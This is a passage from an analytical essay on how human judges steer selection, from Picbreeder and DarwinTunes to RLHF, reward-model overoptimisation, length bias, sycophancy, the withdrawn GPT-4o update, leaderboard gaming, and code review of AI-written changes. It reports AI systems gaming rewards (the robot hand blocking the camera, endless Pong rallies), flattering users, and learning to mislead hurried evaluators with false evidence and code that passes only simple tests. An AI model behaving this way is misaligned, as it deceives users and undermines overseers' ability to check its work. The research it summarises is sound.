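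Picbreeder's long lineages did not produce better-liked pictures. Among pictures with at least one rating, the correlation between total generations and average rating was 0.088, so the number of generations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, and all published pictures averaged 151. Secretan and colleagues stress that 98% of the top-rated pictures took more than 20 generations, beyond what one person usually reaches, but long ancestry was normal on the site.

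The ratings don't show a decline either. They are also weaker evidence than the DarwinTunes test, because users chose which pictures to rate and could see what else was on the site. Users' standards may have risen as the pictures improved. Secretan and colleagues suggest the correlation is also weak because people still admire the *Mona Lisa* however much later art has changed.

Popular pictures seem to have had more top-rated children mainly because more people bred from them. The average top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. However, 1.09 users branched the average top-rated picture, compared with 0.27 for pictures in general, so both groups had about a third of a top-rated child per branching user. This comparison is rough because one user can branch a picture repeatedly.

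### Searching for a picture people had already found

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder and tried to breed them again automatically. They used the same software but replaced the user with a formula that scored how closely each picture matched the target in the brightness of every pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15.

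| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The people whose choices led to the skull chose from about 1,100 pictures over 74 generations, 15 per generation, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. The successful runs also produced clumsier networks than the originals. The crescent's original network had seven functions, and the new ones averaged about 20, because the search had matched the target piece by piece.

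The skull's ancestors explain the failure, because they looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had picked these pictures because they liked them, but a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull discards them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would discard them more reliably. Woolley and Stanley call these necessary intermediate forms *stepping stones*. They also tested whether their formula could work at all by supplying the right network for the simple pattern, so that the search only had to adjust five connections, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

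The comparison is unfair to the automatic search in one respect, because the search had to reach a set target and nobody had asked the users for a skull. If they had bred a lantern instead, it might have become a celebrated picture and a target in the experiment. Woolley and Stanley describe breeding the skull again from scratch as virtually impossible even for a person. Their results show that resemblance is a poor guide to a distant target, but not that people whose tastes wander are good at reaching one.

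Other kinds of search can reach the targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which repeats the Picbreeder experiment with AI models in place of the users, reports that evolution towards a single target still fails on these pictures, that deliberately keeping a diverse population helps, and that gradient descent works well. Gradient descent adjusts all the connections of a fixed network step by step to reduce the error. The search method may still affect how easily a picture can be changed later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the skull's original network with one trained by gradient descent, and reports that Picbreeder's networks commonly handle a picture's main regularities in separate parts of the network. That would make it easier to alter one feature without spoiling the rest.

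### When a change of taste helps

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He started selecting for a car and soon had one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how this led him to *novelty search*, an algorithm that keeps whatever differs most from what it has already found, regardless of any goal.

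Nothing was lost when Stanley changed his mind, because the alien face was still on the site for anyone who preferred it. Picbreeder as a whole had no target, so a picture succeeded if somebody found it interesting. A user who tired of faces could start a line of cars, and the line of faces remained available for others to continue. The site also kept unpopular pictures, which mattered because most top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group.

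A change in the judge's preferences is a bigger problem when the goal doesn't depend on them. If a hospital manager choosing dosing programs starts out selecting for accuracy and gradually comes to prefer attractive charts, patients still need the right dose, and the accuracy of the early generations may be lost before anyone checks for it. Picbreeder users who arrived with a particular picture in mind had a milder version of this problem and often found the site frustrating. Novices with no plan frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

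Even when a search has a goal, not every choice needs to move closer to it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measuring distance to a goal helps a search less as the goal becomes more ambitious. For example, a program that scores simulated robots in a maze by how close they end up to the exit will favour those stuck in a dead end just behind the exit wall over those on the longer route that leads to it.

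Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, had a person watch such robots and pick the promising ones, while novelty search supplied new candidates on request. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster by the clock. The person could safely follow changing hunches because the exit never moved, and whether a robot reached it didn't depend on the person's taste. When the judge's opinion is the only test, there is no such fixed measure of success.

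### What more judges can and cannot fix

Spreading the work over many people deals with fatigue. It also limits the effect of any one person's drifting taste, as long as the work really is spread. On Picbreeder, one user published over 2,500 of the 7,500 pictures, and ten users produced more than half of the top-rated ones.

Pooling several opinions on the same variant also reduces random error, but it cannot touch an error that everyone shares. Suppose each judge's score is off by a shared bias $b$ plus a personal error with a standard deviation of $s$. If the personal errors are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over $n$ judges is

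$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Suppose every judge scores a dosing program 8 points too high because of its polished display, and each also has an independent personal error of 6 points. One judge is typically off by 10 points, the average of nine judges by 8.2, and the average of 25 by 8.1. Adding more judges can't bring the error below 8. The average will still look trustworthy, because the scatter of 25 judges' scores implies an uncertainty of only 6 ÷ √25 = 1.2 points.

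A bias harms selection when it favours some variants over others. One that added 8 points to every program would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a plain program deserves 60 points and a polished one 55. The table gives the chance that the judges' average correctly favours the plain program.

| Judges | No shared bias | All add 8 points for polish | Nobody can see the difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
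| 1 | 72% | 36% | 50% |
| 9 | 96% | 14% | 50% |
| 25 | Over 99% | 4% | 50% |

When judges share a bias, a single judge picks the right program by luck about a third of the time, while a panel of 25 almost never does. In the last column, the chance of picking the right program is 50% however many judges there are.

DarwinTunes escaped both problems because it was trying to improve how pleasing its loops were to listeners. The loops came to resemble Western popular music, but MacCallum claimed only that they were more pleasing to Western listeners, so the taste those listeners share was part of the goal. The volunteers who measured appeal could also check the result reliably, even though they were similar to the judges. With a dosing program, a second panel similar to the first would repeat its mistakes.

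Even where pooling works, it uses ratings that could have gone toward more generations. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, each rating has a noise variance of 7, and the better-scoring half of the variants survive, as in DarwinTunes. With one rating per variant, quality rises by 0.28 a generation. With seven, it rises by 0.56, but the same number of ratings lasts for only a seventh as many generations. Seven generations of single ratings raise quality by almost 2.0 in total, far more than the 0.56 from one generation of pooled ratings, as long as copying is perfect and variation doesn't shrink.

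Imperfect copying can reverse that result. If each round of copying loses 0.30, the population with single ratings declines by about 0.02 a generation, while the one with seven ratings still gains 0.26. DarwinTunes collected fewer than two ratings per loop throughout. Its plateau came mostly from worse copying, but more ratings per loop in the later generations might have raised it.

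## Human ratings as a training signal, and answers that please, 2017 to 2026

People could rate the short loops of DarwinTunes one by one, but a program that learns a video game by trial and error may play for thousands of hours, too long for people to rate all of it. AI researchers turned to a method already used in interactive evolution, a predictor that learns a person's choices and then does most of the judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers call this predictor a *reward model* and train an AI system to get high scores from it.

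### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human choices to train programs that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. They cited Picbreeder among earlier uses of human preferences. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The computer fitted a reward model to all the choices so far, while a learning algorithm adjusted the program to earn more predicted reward. People then compared new clips of the changed behaviour.

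The reward model gives each clip a score, $r$, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If clip A leads by 1 point, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, the chance is 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Without this assumption, a single mistake on an obvious pair could badly distort the scores.

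A simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone having to define a good one. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, and practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours.

But the program could also exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. A computer had made the comparisons from the true game score, so human error was not the cause. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early play and had captured only part of the goal.

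OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another case, in which the human judges were fooled. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More people watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. In the score model, this raises $c$, the share of true quality that the judge can see.

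### Rating written answers

OpenAI later used RLHF to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per set. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model against it, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitated the example answers.

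The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whose ratings the team had not used for training, agreed on 77.3%. If every comparison were equally hard and the raters' errors were independent, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But raters can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so agreement doesn't prove that they picked the better answer.

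InstructGPT was much more useful than its predecessor. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and the second group of raters liked it about as much as the first group did. Raters even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The answers improved in substance as well as appearance. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is strong evidence because a rater can check a summary against the original. Most versions of InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on a separate test of truthfulness. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although raters had preferred it to a model more than 100 times larger.

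### Selection without a population

A breeder keeps a population and discards some of its members. RLHF usually keeps a single model and changes how likely it is to give each possible answer. Even so, the Price equation describes what happens. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in how often a model shows some behaviour after idealised training. In slightly different notation, it is

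$$\Delta \bar{g} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{e^{\eta r}}{Z},\; g\right)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\eta$ is how strongly training favours high rewards. $Z$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the original model's answers. The fraction therefore averages 1 and acts as the answer's relative fitness. The transmission term is missing because the derivation assumes that training reaches its target exactly.

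Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question agree with a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model scores those answers 1 point higher than answers that correct it. Training with $\eta = 1$ raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%, and $\eta = 2$ raises it to 65%. If 1% of the answers had agreed at first, $\eta = 1$ would raise the share to 2.7%. A model that already gives the right answer almost every time therefore has some protection from a faulty reward.

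RLHF also differs from breeding in how often people judge the results. A cattle breeder sees every new calf, but in RLHF a reward model scores most of the answers. People judge again only when developers collect new comparisons on the changed model, and each such cycle is one generation. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle can be repeated indefinitely, but most of the comparisons they used came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was therefore closer to one generation of very strong selection than to many successive generations.

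### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Finding the point where a reward model starts to mislead would take a huge number of human ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human judge with a large reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models to select answers and checked the gold model's scores for those answers.

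They tried two methods of selection. *Best-of-n* generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation increased:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constant $a$ reflects the early gains, and $b$ reflects how quickly they erode. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

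Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n. Keeping the best of about 150 answers puts $d$ at 2 and raises the gold score by 1 standard deviation, the maximum gain. Keeping the best of about 22,000 answers puts $d$ at 3, and the total gain is only 0.75 standard deviations. The smaller reward model's score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

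The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. The penalty for moving away from the original model acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though this result may depend on the settings.

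Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have slowed the gains without reversing them, so the reward models' errors must have been more harmful than that. Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment measures the quality lost when a predictor replaces the judge, but not any loss from the judge's own mistakes.

Later research found the same pattern in newer methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

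How far to push also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence, or $d^2$. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues compare the problem to picking the best of many normally distributed candidates, where each improvement takes a much larger pool. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

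This formula fitted their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, so the formula still needs testing on human preferences.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-measured feature of an answer's appearance in RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack contains readers' votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences between replies in a conversation. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after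 training.

They also trained models without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a chosen length. The win rates in the table show how often a panel of OpenAI models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Preferences | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
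|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training with length as the only reward worked about as well as training with the learned reward models. The panel may have favoured long answers, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training towards a target length seems to have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

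The reward models were the main source of the problem. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.72, and it predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data for length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had learned little besides length. Another of their methods halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so some correction is possible.

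The 2024 work on direct methods found, however, that correcting for length did not prevent the eventual decline from overoptimisation and might have made it worse. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving their answers. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such a quirk in 2023. According to Shapira and colleagues, that work showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

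Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For about 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies higher average scores.

Choosing the best of a larger number of answers made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a system more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, so an average truthfulness score may hide the sycophancy.

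Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might reward agreement. A rater may find it kinder and more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. The second is more likely when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models, but have not tested this.

They also calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, the penalty is 1 point for agreeing with a false belief, which cancels the unearned lead and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20%. To apply it, a developer must detect both the false belief and the agreement. A model might learn to get around an imperfect detector, for example by framing the facts selectively. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but Shapira and colleagues leave open how well their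 version would preserve the other benefits of RLHF.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

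The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users usually press these buttons to rate answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues later conjectured that this kind of rating would be the most prone to sycophancy.

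OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users like agreement, a model that agrees with them more will score higher on these measures in the trial as well as in training.

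OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. The second remedy is stronger, because flattery can keep people satisfied for a long time.

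Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supported this concern with two studies of 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so training a model on their ratings would have rewarded sycophancy.

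### Public votes on chatbots

Members of the public also judge AI models on Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. The site ranks models with the same kind of formula that developers use to turn comparisons into a training reward. Developers advertise their rankings, which gives them a reason to build models that voters like.

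In 2024 the operators introduced *style control*, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and adjusts the ranking for them. Length had the largest effect. Some smaller models fell in the adjusted ranking, while models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Adjusting for length can also remove some real differences in quality from the ranking.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The ranked version was experimental and tuned for conversation. It differed from the model that Meta released to the public, which later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. They changed their rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect.

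In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the site for letting some companies test many versions of a model in private. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. If 27 versions were equally good, but chance moved each one's score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would score about 20 points above its true level.

The operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that any company could submit models for testing and that they published a score only for the version a company released. New votes on that version would gradually remove the effect of luck. But if the 27 versions really differed in how much voters liked their style, the winner would keep that advantage no matter how many new votes came in.

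### Correcting for known biases

Supporters of RLHF can point to large gains in usefulness, some of which do not depend on the raters' taste. They can also argue that developers can measure and correct a known bias, as was attempted with the depth lines for the robot hand, style control and the penalty for agreement. The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument, since OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days.

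These corrections work best when someone can name the unwanted feature and measure it separately from the ratings. A computer can count the words in an answer, and researchers can test for sycophancy with questions whose answers they already know. However, balancing the WebGPT data for length removed the bias but left the reward model poor at identifying the better answers. Any improvement would have required more informative judgements.

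## Evaluators asked to judge work they cannot check, 2022 to 2026

Raters who reward a flattering wrong answer could often spot the error by looking harder. But some errors get through even when raters check as carefully as they can, because the work is beyond their ability to judge. Selection tends to push products towards the limit of what raters can assess.

### Why the limit arrives late

Suppose half the dosing programs in a set are correct for every patient. A quarter have a fault that shows in a short demonstration, and another quarter have a fault that affects only rare patients. The hospital manager approves 80% of the correct programs and 10% of the visibly faulty ones. Her demonstration includes no rare patients, so she also approves 80% of the programs with hidden faults. The number of exact copies made of each program is proportional to its chance of approval.

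| Generation | Correct | Visible fault | Hidden fault | Approved overall | Faulty programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| 1 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 77% | 72% |
| 2 | 66% | 1% | 33% | 80% | 79% |

The first round of selection brings a real improvement. The second adds very little, and the share of correct programs can never pass two-thirds, because the manager can't tell them from programs with hidden faults. She still rejects nine out of ten visibly faulty programs, but hardly any are left. Anyone who audited her first-generation choices would have had good reason to trust them.

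Programs with hidden faults also become more common, rising from a quarter of all programs to a third. If their displays happened to be more polished, and the manager approved 90% of them instead of 80%, they would outnumber the correct programs after six generations.

### Knowledge, time and access

The manager might miss a hidden fault because she knows no pharmacology. A pharmacologist would know what to look for but might have only ten minutes. Even with a week, the pharmacologist could miss the fault if the hospital kept the records of its rare patients private. Hiring experts addresses the lack of knowledge and extending the deadline addresses the lack of time, but the evaluator would still need access to the relevant facts.

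Judges who know a subject can still miss errors when they relax. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The participants preferred the human answers 65% of the time and found them more correct, concise and useful. But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation, so they chose a misleading ChatGPT answer in roughly a quarter of all comparisons. In interviews, they said ChatGPT's polite, textbook-like style and thoroughness had made them less vigilant.

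Current models make fewer mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2023. That helps users, but it doesn't show that people have become better at catching the mistakes that remain.

### Training a model against hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. It compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

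One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. The other task was to write a program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test. The problems had an average of 34 tests each.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to learn a reward from. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

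Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, and they paid more for correct judgements. Evaluators did not know whether an output was produced before or after training. The comparison covered 250 problems per task.

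Training the model made evaluators approve more of its outputs, though the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The false positive rate in the table is how often evaluators approved a wrong output on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
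| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors after the training, as did more than 70% of the others.

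The trained question-answering models produced more convincing false evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the crash-prone lines that evaluators looked for first. One of its wrong programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. It would have passed four randomly chosen official tests about once in 200 tries. People tend to write simple tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple ones.

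On the questions, the evaluators mainly lacked time. The passages ran to nearly 4,000 words, which take about fifteen minutes to read, and unhurried readers had been able to agree on the right answers. The same evaluators might have done much better with twenty minutes each.

A model need not aim to mislead to produce these results, despite the paper's title. In the dosing example, the approval rate for faulty programs rises from 45% to 72% in one generation only because the manager removes the faults she can see. To check the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and false positives rose far less than with the imperfect rewards.

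### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found serious problems with the question-answering half. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they had no way to determine which answer was right.

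The model in training also saw little of each passage, because the code cut passages to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, training could only make it more persuasive.

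They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer language model that could read it, and having that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the whole passage.

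Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the information deliberately, because real judges often work without the full facts and human judges in earlier debate research had done the same. Chandna and colleagues answered that those earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper had never mentioned withholding information.

The critics are right that this was not ordinary RLHF. In the score model, a reward model that cannot see the passage has a $c$ of zero, so selection based on its judgments can improve only appearance. Restoring the passage raised $c$, and quality improved. Together, the two experiments fit the idea of a competence limit rather well, because the same kind of training improved accuracy when the judge could see the passage and improved only persuasion when it couldn't.

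They do not show how often commercial training crosses the limit. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the repair.

The programming result has held up better, partly because it has had less scrutiny. The model's reward did depend on whether its programs worked, though only two easy tests checked this. The critics found that the experiment's code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model to see how much this mattered. There were only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely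 statistically significant.

### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Professional programmers also judge code under time pressure. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews the change before merging it. Later changes build on the merged code, so reviewers act as selectors.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

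| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, reviewers commented on about 39 and left 61 without comment. By the end there were 310, of which they commented on about 65 and left 245. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests in total, but the number without comment had quadrupled. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

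The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Programmers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so these measures may miss the same problems that reviewers miss.

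Human review has declined less in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests they paid less attention to each line.

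Code reviewers report the same strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked between 242 and 317 of the survey respondents each question about how review had changed since AI began writing code.

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
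|---|---|---|
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Finding code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Authors unable to explain a change | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. Another interviewee used to review trusted colleagues' code less strictly, but now reviewed every change as strictly as an intern's. When authors can't explain their own code, reviewers can no longer ask them for facts such as whether an odd feature was intentional.

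In Newman and colleagues' survey, most respondents who used AI to review code thought it had made their reviews better and faster, but none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that the tools are useless. The respondents' confidence is also weak evidence that the tools help, since a reviewer who misses a fault has no reason to think the review went badly. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and the most frustrated may have been the most likely to answer.

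### What a formal proof settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a non-public model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about eight years of full-time work. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without these proofs could contain errors.

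When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, barring a bug in the checker. Nobody needs to understand the argument to be confident of that. But a mathematician still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what the manuscript claims.

Suppose a model is used to prove a theorem about all numbers of a certain kind, but a mistake in the formal definition requires them to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or important. Formal checking therefore greatly reduces what people have to read, perhaps from a hundred pages of proof to a page of definitions, but they still need to know the subject to judge it.

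### Experts judging answers to their own questions

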